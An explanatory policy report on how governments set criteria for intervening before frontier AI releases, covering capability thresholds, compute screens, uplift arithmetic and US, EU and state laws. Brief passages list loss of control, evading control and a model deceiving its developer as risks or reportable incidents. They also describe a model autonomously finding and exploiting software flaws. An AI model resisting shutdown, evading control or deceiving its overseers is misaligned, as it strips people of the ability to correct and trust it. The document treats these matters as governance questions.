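# How Governments Decide Which Frontier AI Risks Justify Intervention Before Release, and How Unclear Criteria Delay Preparation

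## Frontier models and what governments can do before release

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that matches or exceeds the most capable ones in use at the time, so a frontier model may be ordinary a year later. A general-purpose model is a single system that can write software, answer questions, read documents and carry out long tasks on a computer. Claude Fable 5.2, from the American company Anthropic, and GPT-6.2 Astra, from its rival OpenAI, were among the newest frontier models in November 2026. In *AI #195*, an issue of his newsletter, Zvi put the two level on one composite index of capability.

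Governments increasingly want to examine, delay or restrict frontier models before the public can use them. Useful and dangerous abilities often coincide. For example, a model that is good at repairing software is usually good at breaking into it. A company that sells access through its own servers can withdraw a model after release, but by then attackers may have used it for weeks. If the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers that training produces, which let anyone with enough hardware run a copy), nobody can recall it. A pre-release intervention is any step a government takes before general availability, from a request for information to a ban.

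### From training to general release

A developer first trains the model by adjusting billions of numerical settings until the model predicts text and code well. Further training then shapes how it follows instructions. Employees usually start using the model before customers do. Much American policy in 2026 formed around one such model, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic gave its staff access to an early version on 24 February 2026, six weeks before it announced the model. In a risk report, Anthropic described heavy internal use, including for coding and generating data, while the public had no access.

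Trusted partners came next. These organisations receive a model before the public does, usually to repair their defences. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced a programme on 7 April that let eleven outside organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, use Mythos Preview to look for flaws in important software. More than 40 others that build or maintain such software also got access. On 2 June Anthropic added roughly 150 organisations in more than 15 countries, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*.

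The last stage is general release, when anyone who signs up or pays can use the model. Anthropic did not plan a general release for Mythos Preview. According to *Behold Mythos!*, a summary of the next generation's launch, Anthropic gave selected partners Claude Mythos 5 and subscribers Claude Fable 5, a public version with extra precautions.

"Release" can therefore mean several different dates, and a rule has to specify which one it uses. President Trump's Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) created a voluntary review for models with strong cyber capabilities. The review window lasts up to 30 days and ends when the developer shares the model with other trusted partners, which may be months before public sale. A rule that applied only at general release would not cover the period when employees, and the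 software agents they run, already use the model every day.

### Who examines the models

The National Security Agency (NSA), the Defense Department's signals intelligence service, gathers foreign communications and protects the government's most sensitive networks. In August 2026, *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that the agency was taking a key role in the voluntary testing programme, though its deputy director did not say which companies were participating. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, defends civilian federal networks and helps hospitals, utilities and local governments defend theirs.

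The third, CAISI, is the Commerce Department's AI testing centre at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) reported that it was allocated $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and that in November it had no permanent leader and was no longer publishing its research.

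That counterpart is the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which tests frontier models by agreement with their developers. The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act. The office is the only one of the five bodies whose main task is to enforce a law written for such models.

### The range of interventions

These bodies and their governments can do a lot short of a ban. The steps below are listed from mildest to strongest.

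- Publishing guidance. In October 2026 NIST, the NSA and CISA issued ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation, which ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* summarises.
- Collecting information. President Biden's order of 2023 required developers to submit the results of their own safety tests, according to Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (2026).
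- Testing by agreement. CAISI reviews some models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and xAI under voluntary agreements, the broadcaster CNA reported in May 2026.
- Early access for a fixed period. Under Executive Order 14409 developers may give the government up to 30 days with a model before other partners receive it.
- Tying public contracts to a review. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, urged the administration in May 2026 to withhold contracts from companies that fail one, as CNA also reported.
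- Compulsory review. A bill of November 2026, the American AI Security Act, would oblige developers to give the NSA access before deployment, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.
- Suspending access. The Trump administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber capabilities, a step that the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) contrasts with the voluntary design of the June order.
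- Halting development. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a government power to stop work on any model too powerful to contain easily, as The Business Times reported in *‘Beyond our control’*.

Of the strongest measures, the administration has already used suspension, but compulsory federal review and a power to halt development were still proposals in late November 2026. Tam noted that month in *Emerging Frontier AI Safety Requirements* that none of the federal bills that would impose mandatory requirements had become law.

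Developers can also face pressure to participate when the law does not require it. Trevor Horwitz, an information security officer whom TechTarget interviewed about the June order, expected participation to become "an unofficial requirement." A developer that sells to federal agencies has an obvious reason to take part. In *The Many Open Questions*, Conner (2026) called the arrangement a de facto licensing system, although the order disclaims any power to create mandatory licensing.

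The strength of a compulsory review also depends greatly on what happens if the reviewers do not finish in time. A drug stays off the market until its maker has shown that it is safe, so a slow review delays its release. Under the American AI Security Act, the NSA would have 30 days to review a model, with a possible 30-day extension, and the developer would generally have to carry out its recommendations before deployment. But if the government missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead, according to MeriTalk. An understaffed agency would therefore matter far more under the Act, because models could be released before their reviews were finished.

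### Hazard, threshold, screen, uplift and safeguards

Suppose a developer has finished a model that can find an unknown flaw in a bank's software and write the code to exploit it. This ability is a hazard, meaning a source of possible harm. Risk combines the size of a harm with the chance that it will happen. The same hazard poses little risk if the model stays on an isolated computer, but a great deal if a criminal group can use it.

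A risk threshold is a limit on how likely a harm of a given size may be. In a hypothetical case, a government might decide that no release may carry more than a one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of shutting down the national payment system. Such a limit directly addresses what the public cares about, but officials would find it very hard to apply because they would need to know how many attackers would use the model, which systems those attackers would target, and how quickly banks would repair their software.

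Officials therefore often use a capability threshold, a level of ability at which they treat a model as dangerous. The threshold might be the ability to break into a defended test network without human help, which testers can check in a laboratory. But capability is only a proxy for risk, and one can change without the other. If every bank fixed the flaws in its software, the risk from the model would fall even though its ability stayed the same.

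Testing of this kind takes skilled people and time, so governments look for a screen, a quick first test that selects which models or developers get closer attention. One common screen is training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Another is a company's spending or revenue. For example, Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed covering companies that spend at least $100 million a year on computing to train frontier models or earn at least $500 million a year from AI products. Neither figure shows whether a model has a dangerous capability, such as breaking into a bank's computer systems, so a screen could miss a small developer with an unusually capable model.

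Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* defines it slightly differently, as the help a model provides beyond a person's existing knowledge. The difference matters for the bank. A beginner might learn a great deal from the new model, which is large uplift on the second definition. But if the beginner could have learned the same from a model already on sale, the new release adds almost nothing to the danger. The reverse may be true for an expert, who learns little from the model but can use it to complete a search for flaws in days instead of months.

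Safeguards are measures meant to stop people from using a model's dangerous abilities. The developer can train the model to refuse certain requests, run classifiers (separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests or answers), or limit who gets access. An examiner who tested Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 with safeguards switched off, for example, could put both on the same side of a capability threshold. Yet Anthropic thought only Fable 5 fit for general use, and said that even Fable 5's safeguards were imperfect. A government therefore has to decide whether its threshold applies to a model with or without its safeguards.

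### Five decisions

A government that wants to act on the flaw-finding model must make five decisions that build on one another. The first is which harms justify action. These could be limited to attacks on computers, or could also include help with biological and chemical weapons or a loss of human control over AI systems. The second is which models to examine, since nobody can test them all. The third is the capability level at which a model becomes too dangerous to release as planned. The fourth is what evidence would show that a model has reached that level, such as a developer's own report, a score on a standard test or a trial attack by experts. The fifth is what action follows.

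A government's threat criteria are the stated conditions under which it treats a model as dangerous enough to act on. They can be clear about one decision without addressing another. The June order names cyberattack as its harm and describes a voluntary review, but it leaves the capability level to a classified process under the NSA's director. The White House then finalised the testing framework in August 2026 without releasing it, as CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In October, Conner still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

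A gap like this may delay preparation. If a developer knows that officials worry about cyberattacks, but not how capable a model must be before they would intervene, it cannot easily judge which tests to run or whether to leave a month free for a review. A water utility cannot tell when its repairs must be finished. Both have a lead time, which is the time an organisation needs to get ready after learning that it must prepare. That time starts only when they know enough to begin.

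### How cyber capability became the American concern

American policy initially covered more than cyberattacks. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe and secure development of AI, on 30 October 2023. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen AI companies promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. The promises were not legally binding, and each company chose its own thresholds. President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office. For more than a year afterwards, his administration favoured rapid development and treated safety rules largely as an obstacle.

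On 7 April 2026, Anthropic claimed that Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities in a few weeks, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Many were zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's developers. The company said the model had found nearly all of them without human steering and had also written many of the programs that exploit them.

Three examples illustrated the claim. In OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, the model found a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. In FFmpeg, a program that a wide range of software uses to handle video, it found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most of the world's servers, it combined several flaws to let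 an ordinary user take complete control of a machine. The maintainers had fixed all of these flaws by the time of the announcement. For many flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published only cryptographic hashes, short codes that could later prove what it had known without giving attackers the details.

Anthropic traced these abilities to the model's general skill at coding and reasoning. If that is right, cyber capability is hard to separate from ordinary commercial progress, because any developer that makes a model better at programming also makes it more useful for attacks. Anthropic responded by giving defenders a head start. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the partners' work and $4 million in donations to open-source security organisations. In the model's system card, its main safety document, Anthropic said it decided against general availability because of the large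 increase in capabilities.

Most of this evidence came from a company with a product to sell, and some industry experts suspected that the warnings were marketing. Other evidence also suggested that the risk was real. Boak and O'Brien (2026), in *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*, reported that UK AISI had tested the model and found it a "step up" on its predecessors, at least against weakly defended systems. They also quoted David Sacks, a frequent critic of Anthropic who was until recently the White House's AI adviser, as saying the cyber warning was "more on the real side". Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told a conference that other companies would have similar systems within months, and that Chinese models with downloadable weights would follow a year to eighteen months after that.

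Finance officials responded first. On the day of the announcement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Federal Reserve chair Jerome Powell gathered the heads of several of the largest American banks in Washington at short notice to make sure they were protecting their systems, The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic’s AI model scare sparks urgent US warning to bank CEOs*. Mueller (2026) later linked Bessent's concern to the networks that carry payments between banks, where an outage would stop money from moving, in *Threats to US payment rails helped trigger Bessent’s AI worries*. Officials in Canada and Britain also met bankers about the model, according to Arab News' *White House and Anthropic CEO discuss working together*.

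In February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products after a contract dispute with the Pentagon, but a judge blocked that instruction in March. On 17 April, Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, met Amodei. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026) reported that the administration wanted wider access to Mythos. Officials were therefore seeking the model for their own use while they worried about its spread.

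By early May they were discussing government tests. Under one plan, the Pentagon would have led safety testing of models for use by federal, state and local government. One of Axios' sources said work on the plan had begun before Mythos, so the announcement may have sped up a change already under way. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, spoke of releasing future models only once "proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

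Trump signed a much milder order on 2 June. TechTarget cited reports that an earlier draft had allowed up to 90 days for review; the final order allowed 30 and kept the scheme voluntary. It focused almost entirely on cyber defence, which the Congressional Research Service saw as part of a shift towards security and away from AI safety, meaning aligning systems with human values. Early access is also more useful against cyberattacks than against many other harms, because a bank that learns of a flaw in time can repair it.

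## Which harms count, and what a model must be able to do to cause them

Governments describe the harms that worry them differently. California and New York measure them in deaths and dollars. The EU describes a type of effect on its market. President Trump's order of June 2026 names an ability but does not say how much harm it would have to threaten. These choices come before testing, because a test result means little until someone has said what damage the tested ability could do.

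*California SB 53* (State of California, 2025) became law in September 2025. New York's legislature had passed the RAISE Act that June (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025). According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, the governor signed it on 19 December 2025 and signed a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026. The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. In Europe, the AI Act defines "systemic risk", and the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code of practice, describes how developers can meet the AI Act's duties. The table compares these texts with the White House order. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

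| | California, and New York as amended | New York as passed in 2025 | EU AI Act and code of practice | US Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Term | Catastrophic risk | Critical harm | Systemic risk | Covered frontier model |
| Size of harm | More than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property, in one incident | 100 or more people dead or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damages | No figure; a significant impact on the EU market | None stated |
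| Causal link | The developer's activity will "materially contribute" to the harm | The developer's activity "caused or materially enabled" it, with a stricter test if another person did the harm | The risk is specific to the most advanced capabilities and can spread at scale | None stated |
| Routes to harm | Expert-level help with a CBRN weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight; evading control | A CBRN weapon; conduct without meaningful human intervention that would be a crime | CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and others that the developer identifies | Advanced cyber capabilities |
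| Words left open | Foreseeable, material, serious, expert-level, meaningful | Serious, materially, substantial, probable | Significant, at scale | Advanced |

### Deaths, dollars and causes in the state laws

A risk threshold needs both a size of harm and a probability, but California and New York specify only the size. Both laws require a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material" without defining those words. Two developers could disagree about whether a one-in-ten-thousand chance of 60 deaths is material, and both could defend their reading.

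If an incident kills 40 people and breaks the arms of 20 more, it passes the limit of 50 only if a broken arm is a "serious injury", another term the laws leave undefined. The harm must also come from a single incident. A thousand ransomware attacks costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but none would come near the limit unless a court treated the whole campaign as one incident. Property can be tangible or intangible, though New York's text excludes falls in share value. A payment system outage is harder to classify, because it could stop billions of dollars of trade without destroying anything.

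The figure of 50 replaced a higher limit late in the drafting of SB 53. A California Assembly committee analysis describes an earlier draft with a limit of 100 people, close to the one in New York's first version. The findings at the start of the enacted law do not explain the change. New York then adopted California's definition, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026).

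The amendment also changed New York's causation requirement. Most large harms from a model would involve another person, such as a terrorist who follows its advice. Under the original bill, harm done by such a person counted against the developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the person's conduct was reasonably foreseeable as a "probable consequence", and better design or security could reasonably have prevented the harm. An attack by one user in fifty million is foreseeable but hardly probable, so a strict reading might have excluded the case lawmakers had in mind. The amended law requires only that the developer's activity materially contribute to the harm, although a developer may still argue that someone else was responsible.

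A material contribution is probably easier to show than causation in the usual legal sense. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) would require, as a minimum, that the model cause the harm, and points to the "but-for" test, under which a model causes a harm only if the harm would not have happened without it. If an expert saves two months by using a model to make a poison but would have finished anyway, the model fails this test, yet it may well have contributed materially. The paper also suggests limiting the scope to direct effects, which would include an attack by a malicious user but exclude the hardship of workers who lose their jobs to AI.

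Both state laws exclude information that people can already get in much the same form from a source other than a foundation model, their term for a broadly trained general-purpose model. A nerve agent recipe therefore doesn't count if it is in a library book, but it does count if the only other source is a rival's chatbot. For information, at least, the states compare a new model with a world without foundation models.

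### The EU's longer list

The EU code restates three essential features of a systemic risk. The risk must be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market. That impact must be able to spread at scale along the value chain, from the developer to the businesses that build on its model and to their customers.

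Developers that sign the code always assess four risks:

- CBRN attacks or accidents that a model makes easier or more damaging.
- Loss of control, when people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.
- Large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including attacks on critical infrastructure.
- Harmful manipulation, meaning the strategic distortion of what large populations or important decision-makers believe or do.

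CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that developers must also look for other systemic risks. The code's examples include major accidents, environmental damage, the concentration of power, and threats to privacy, democratic processes and non-human welfare.

A developer cannot study everything on such a list equally closely, so the code describes features that suggest a systemic risk. For example, the risk may grow with a model's capability or reach, or materialise faster than anyone can respond. It may also set off other risks, be hard to reverse, or let a few people do disproportionate harm. A developer can use these features to set priorities, but not to determine how large an effect on the market must be to count as "significant".

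### Incidents that fall between the lists

Suppose a criminal gang uses a model to break into a group of hospitals. Its members choose every target and approve every step, and 60 patients die when equipment fails. The toll exceeds 50, but the incident does not fit the definition in California or New York because nobody made a CBRN weapon, the model stayed under its user's control, and people supervised the cyberattack. Both state laws therefore largely exclude the danger behind much of federal policy, which is a capable attacker using a model as a tool. The EU's cyber-offence risk covers it, and the model might well pass the threshold in the US order.

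Suppose a terrorist group releases a toxin with expert-level help from a model, and 60 people die. The amended state laws and the EU code cover this case. New York's original bill would have required at least 100 victims. The US order covers it only if the same model is also very good at hacking.

Only the EU code would cover a campaign of false, personalised messages that misled millions of voters. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) notes that SB 53 focuses on catastrophic risk and leaves aside more immediate concerns such as bias, misinformation and privacy.

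The EU definition also has gaps. It covers only risks specific to the most advanced capabilities, so it may exclude fraud automated by a less advanced model, however much the victims lose. It may also exclude an attack whose effects never reach the EU market.

The states set a much lower bar for reporting incidents. A loss of control qualifies if it injures one person. A model deceiving its developer qualifies even if nobody is injured, provided that the deception happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Officials could therefore receive many reports about a model that never comes close to causing 50 deaths.

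### For and against a cyber-only list

The June order tells officials to measure "advanced cyber capabilities" and mentions no other danger. One argument for this narrow scope is that it fits the rest of the order. The order sets up a clearinghouse where the Treasury, the NSA and CISA work with companies to find and confirm software flaws and distribute patches. It also asks CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools. Officials can use what they learn from early access in this system, which produces software patches but no defenses against toxins.

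A short list of harms is also easier to administer. The NSA's director decides which models to designate, and the agency already knows a great deal about computer attacks. Its testers can have a model attack a copy of a real network, whereas nobody can safely rehearse the release of a pathogen. Koessler and colleagues note that different government departments may hold information about different risks, so each harm added to the list would probably bring another agency into the decision.

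Anthropic traced Mythos Preview's hacking skill to general ability in coding and reasoning, and there is no reason to expect such ability to help only hackers. A model could give dangerous advice on biology while scoring below the cyber threshold. If a developer managed to remove a model's hacking skill, the model would no longer be subject to the review, even though it kept its knowledge of biology. California's legislature named hacking, biological attacks and loss of control together when it explained the need for SB 53. IAPS, a policy research institute, called the order's focus understandable but asked what future models may do.

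The argument from software patches is also weaker than it looks. Defences against a biological attack, such as stocks of medicine, take far longer to build than a patch, and officials who need years to prepare would gain more from an early warning than those who need weeks.

Once the government has a covered model, the order does not expressly stop it from testing for other dangers, within any limits on use agreed with the developer. But a model must first qualify on its cyber abilities, and the order does not specify what should happen if testers find another danger. A cyber-only list is therefore a reasonable way to choose which models defenders should see early, but a poor way to decide which are safe to release. A model that falls below the threshold has not passed a general safety review.

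### From a harm to a capability threshold

None of these definitions specifies what testers should measure, so officials also need a threat scenario, an account of how an attacker would go from intending harm to causing it. They find the step that stops most attackers today, then set the capability threshold at the ability a model would need to get an attacker past it.

Koessler and colleagues recommend first deciding how much risk is acceptable, then building a risk model, which maps the paths from an AI model's abilities and other conditions to the harm. The map can then show the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the acceptable amount. A complete map is extremely difficult to draw for a technology with so many uses, so they suggest beginning with a few important scenarios.

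An invented group that wants to shut down a regional payment network shows how this works. It first needs a foothold in the operator's office computers, and half of such groups get one with stolen passwords. From there it has to reach the machines that settle payments, which one in five of the remaining groups manages. Finally it needs an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a flaw in the settlement software. Only one in a hundred of the groups that get this far can write one. The chance that an attempt succeeds is

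0.5 × 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.001, or 0.1%.

A model that made the foothold certain would only double this figure, but one that raised the chance of writing the exploit from 1% to 5% would multiply it by five, to 0.5%. Writing the exploit is the main obstacle for attackers, so the capability threshold should measure that ability. A model might cross the threshold if it can write a working exploit for well-defended settlement software on behalf of someone who could not write one alone.

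The main obstacle differs for other harms. Koessler and colleagues describe one way to divide a biological attack into stages: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. A model that helps only with ideation adds little danger if attackers usually fail to produce enough of the agent or to make it spread. The main obstacle can also change as models improve. If models began to write the payment exploit successfully every time, the main obstacle would be getting from the office computers to the settlement machines. A threshold based on writing exploits would then miss most of the further progress that mattered.

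### The same model with twenty attempts and with two

Testers can measure how well a model writes exploits, but they can't learn from the model how many groups will try to use it. Suppose 20 groups attempt the payment attack each year. Without the model, the expected number of successful attacks is 20 × 0.001, or 0.02 a year. With it, the number is 20 × 0.005, or 0.10. The model therefore adds 0.08 expected successful attacks a year, or one about every twelve years. If only two groups try, it adds 0.008 a year, or one every 125 years.

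If a government decided that no release may add more than 0.01 expected events a year, the model would reach eight times that limit with 20 attempts a year but would pass with two. Its abilities and test scores would be the same in both cases. The model passes only if there are no more than 2.5 attempts a year, and tests of the model don't measure how many attempts people will make.

Officials can run the same arithmetic backwards to help turn a limit on risk into a limit on capability. The government could let the success rate rise from 0.1% to 0.15% if there were 20 attempts, or to 0.6% if there were two. An official who does not know how many groups are trying cannot tell which threshold to set.

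The number of attempts may also depend on the model. If easier exploits led six groups to try instead of two, the expected number of successes would rise from 0.002 to 0.030. The release would then add 0.028, nearly three times the limit, rather than the 0.008 it seemed to add.

Companies and governments each hold part of the information this calculation needs. According to Koessler and colleagues, companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about malicious actors and society's weak points. The EU code lists the number, capacity and motivation of malicious actors among the sources of risk a developer should consider, but developers are badly placed to count these actors. The NSA may be better placed, but the US order refers only to a model's cyber capabilities, so its text does not show whether the expected number of attackers affects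 the threshold.

A limit on added risk also needs a baseline to measure from. Suppose a rival already sells a model that is just as good at writing exploits. The new release adds no risk and passes if the baseline includes the rival's model, but it adds 0.08 and fails if the baseline includes neither model. With the rival's model included, a government would block the first dangerous model, but if that model reached the market anyway, the government would allow every equally dangerous one after it. Koessler and colleagues leave the choice of baseline open but insist that regulators define it. They warn against letting each company include the models it expects its competitors to release, because each could then justify behaving recklessly by saying that the others would.

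Limiting total risk would avoid the baseline problem but create another. With 20 attempts a year, the payment network faces 0.02 expected attacks before anyone releases a model, so a limit of 0.01 on the total would block even a model that added no danger.

### Why governments mostly limit capability

Koessler and colleagues consider limits on risk better in principle. Such limits can use the same unit for a cyberattack and a biological attack, so a developer can see where extra safety work would do the most good. A company that accepts a limit in advance will also find it harder to decide that a finished model's risk is acceptable after all. And a limit on risk leaves the company free to find the cheapest way to meet it.

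Nobody can yet estimate the risk reliably, because there have been few incidents to learn from, the worst harms are rare, and researchers understand poorly how AI systems work and why they fail. A company would also have a reason to produce a low estimate, and could do so by adjusting the many uncertain assumptions involved. Koessler and colleagues suggest having a different assessor evaluate each step of an attack, which would make the final estimate harder to manipulate. They recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions.

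Someone still has to choose the acceptable risk, and experience in older industries suggests that this would be hard even with good estimates. American aviation rules allow a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a member of the public's yearly risk of death unacceptable above one in 10,000 and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey that includes limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. A British limit for the transport of dangerous substances accepted a yearly chance of one in a million, while a Swiss limit for tunnels and fixed installations accepted only one in a hundred billion. The two limits differed by a factor of 100,000, even though the regulators had far more accident data than anyone has for AI.

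The scope of a limit matters as much as the number. American regulators once allowed a risk of 30 in a million for each of three dangers in a rocket launch: debris, toxic release and blast. They later replaced these with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three combined, about the same total. If a government applied the limit of 0.01 separately to ten kinds of cyberattack, it would accept up to 0.1 expected events a year in total. The period also matters, because a twelve-month limit could miss a biological weapon that takes several years to develop.

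A threshold that ignores likelihood can be too strict or too lenient. Koessler and colleagues found that companies mostly asked whether an ability could lead to large-scale harm, and gave little attention to how likely that harm was. They worry that this makes thresholds too strict where there are few attackers or good defences, as in the payment example with two attempts. A threshold could also be too lenient if a company sets it expecting a handful of attackers and there are many more.

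The EU code comes closest to the combination that Koessler and colleagues recommend. Developers that sign it write scenarios, model the paths to harm and estimate the probability and severity of each risk. They then define measurable capability tiers, including at least one that the model has not reached, and add a safety margin in case tests have missed an ability or safeguards fail. But the risk estimate can be as simple as the word "moderate" or as detailed as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. Officials could check only the more detailed estimate against a numerical limit.

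### The ladders that companies wrote

SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act require large developers to publish the thresholds they use to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk, but neither law sets those thresholds. Governments therefore judge models partly by thresholds that companies first wrote for their own use.

The 15 April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), has two levels, High and Critical. A model is High if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and Critical if it could open new ones. In cybersecurity, a High model removes an obstacle that keeps attackers from working at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-defended targets. A Critical model could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without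 human help. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards for a High model before release, and for a Critical model during development as well.

The framework defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. California law sets the limits at 50 people and $1 billion. A company could therefore set thresholds that are sensible for the disasters it had in mind but too high to catch many incidents that the law calls catastrophic.

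Anthropic's levels for chemical and biological weapons are CB-1 and CB-2. CB-1 describes a model that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use known weapons capable of catastrophic damage. CB-2 describes a model that could help more expert and better-resourced groups use novel weapons to cause damage far beyond that of past catastrophes. OpenAI's High level for biology is close to CB-1 because it also concerns helping novices with known threats. The two Anthropic levels need different tests, because a trial with students is weak evidence of how much a model would help a specialist team. Neither level covers the hacking ability that led Anthropic to hold back Mythos Preview.

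These ladders are more specific than the laws and, as in the payment example, they define capability by whether a model removes a named obstacle. But "significantly" and "reasonably well-defended" leave almost as much room for judgement as "material". Koessler and colleagues point out that capability thresholds set without a common limit on risk can allow quite different amounts of danger in different fields. No published figure shows whether a model just below High in cybersecurity is more or less dangerous than one just below CB-1.

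Companies can also change their thresholds. By late 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic's policy had reached version 2.2 and Google DeepMind's version 3.0. Revision makes sense while the science is changing, but a company may also be tempted to raise a threshold that its next model is about to cross. California requires large developers to publish and justify any material change to their policies within 30 days. The public would learn of a new threshold, but possibly only after the company had started using it.

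### How far companies have kept the Seoul promise

The sixteen companies that signed in Seoul were largely free to choose how to define the risks they would treat as intolerable. Koessler and colleagues explain that a company could define its thresholds by capabilities, estimated risk, safeguards or the setting in which people would use the model. A company could therefore keep this part of the promise without stating a probability.

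Publication has progressed but is incomplete. In June 2024, Koessler and colleagues counted three frontier companies with published capability thresholds: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. By late 2025, the Future of Life Institute also listed frameworks from Meta and xAI. It listed none for the three Chinese developers in its comparison, DeepSeek, Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. Of these, only Z.ai had signed in Seoul, under its earlier name, Zhipu AI. The comparison covered eight companies, so it does not show how many of the sixteen signatories have published.

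In the findings of SB 53, California's legislature accepted that the major developers had made safety frameworks an industry practice, but said that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public. It gave this as its reason for making the reports compulsory.

The companies' promise to hold back any model whose risks exceeded their thresholds is much harder to check. Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from general release shows that a company will sometimes accept a commercial cost. But each developer judges for itself whether its safeguards are good enough, and when a model goes on sale, outsiders cannot tell whether the company met its threshold or interpreted it generously. High, Critical, CB-1 and CB-2 are also capability thresholds, which mark where a company must take more care but not how much risk it would find intolerable.

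In Seoul, government ministers also declared that they intended to identify the thresholds at which the risks of frontier AI would be severe without safeguards. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate actors to define how much risk is acceptable, since the public bears the harm. More than two years after the declaration, California and New York have specified how large a harm must be but not how probable, the EU asks developers to draw up the risk tiers themselves, and the US federal government has assigned the task to a classified process.

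## Which models are examined, and when

A capability threshold is useful only if someone tests the models that might cross it. Developers release new models, and new versions of old ones, far faster than CAISI could test them on its budget. The screen that selects models for testing should place almost no burden on the developers it rules out. It should also identify models early, because an agency that first learns of a model in the week of its release has no time to arrange tests.

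To choose which models to examine, governments have used training compute, the developer's revenue or spending, designation by an official, and comparison with the best existing models. The EU, California and New York each combine at least two of these criteria.

### Counting operations

Compute is popular partly because a developer can estimate it in one line. During training, a computer reads text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it predicts what comes next, then works out how to adjust the model's parameters, its numerical settings. In a standard large language model, the two steps together take about six arithmetic operations per parameter. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) therefore offer this approximation:

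training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is a number of floating-point operations, or FLOP. For a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens, it is

6 × 100 billion × 15 trillion = 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

With 20 trillion tokens, the figure would be 1.2 × 10²⁵. The extra text would take the model from just under the EU's limit of 10²⁵ to just over it. Both versions would stay well under 10²⁶, the limit in California, in New York and in President Biden's revoked 2023 order. A model of this size would need about 167 trillion tokens to reach that limit.

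Few organisations can afford computation on this scale. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculated in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100, a common AI chip, performs 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week at full speed. A thousand of them would need about a year to reach 10²⁵ operations.

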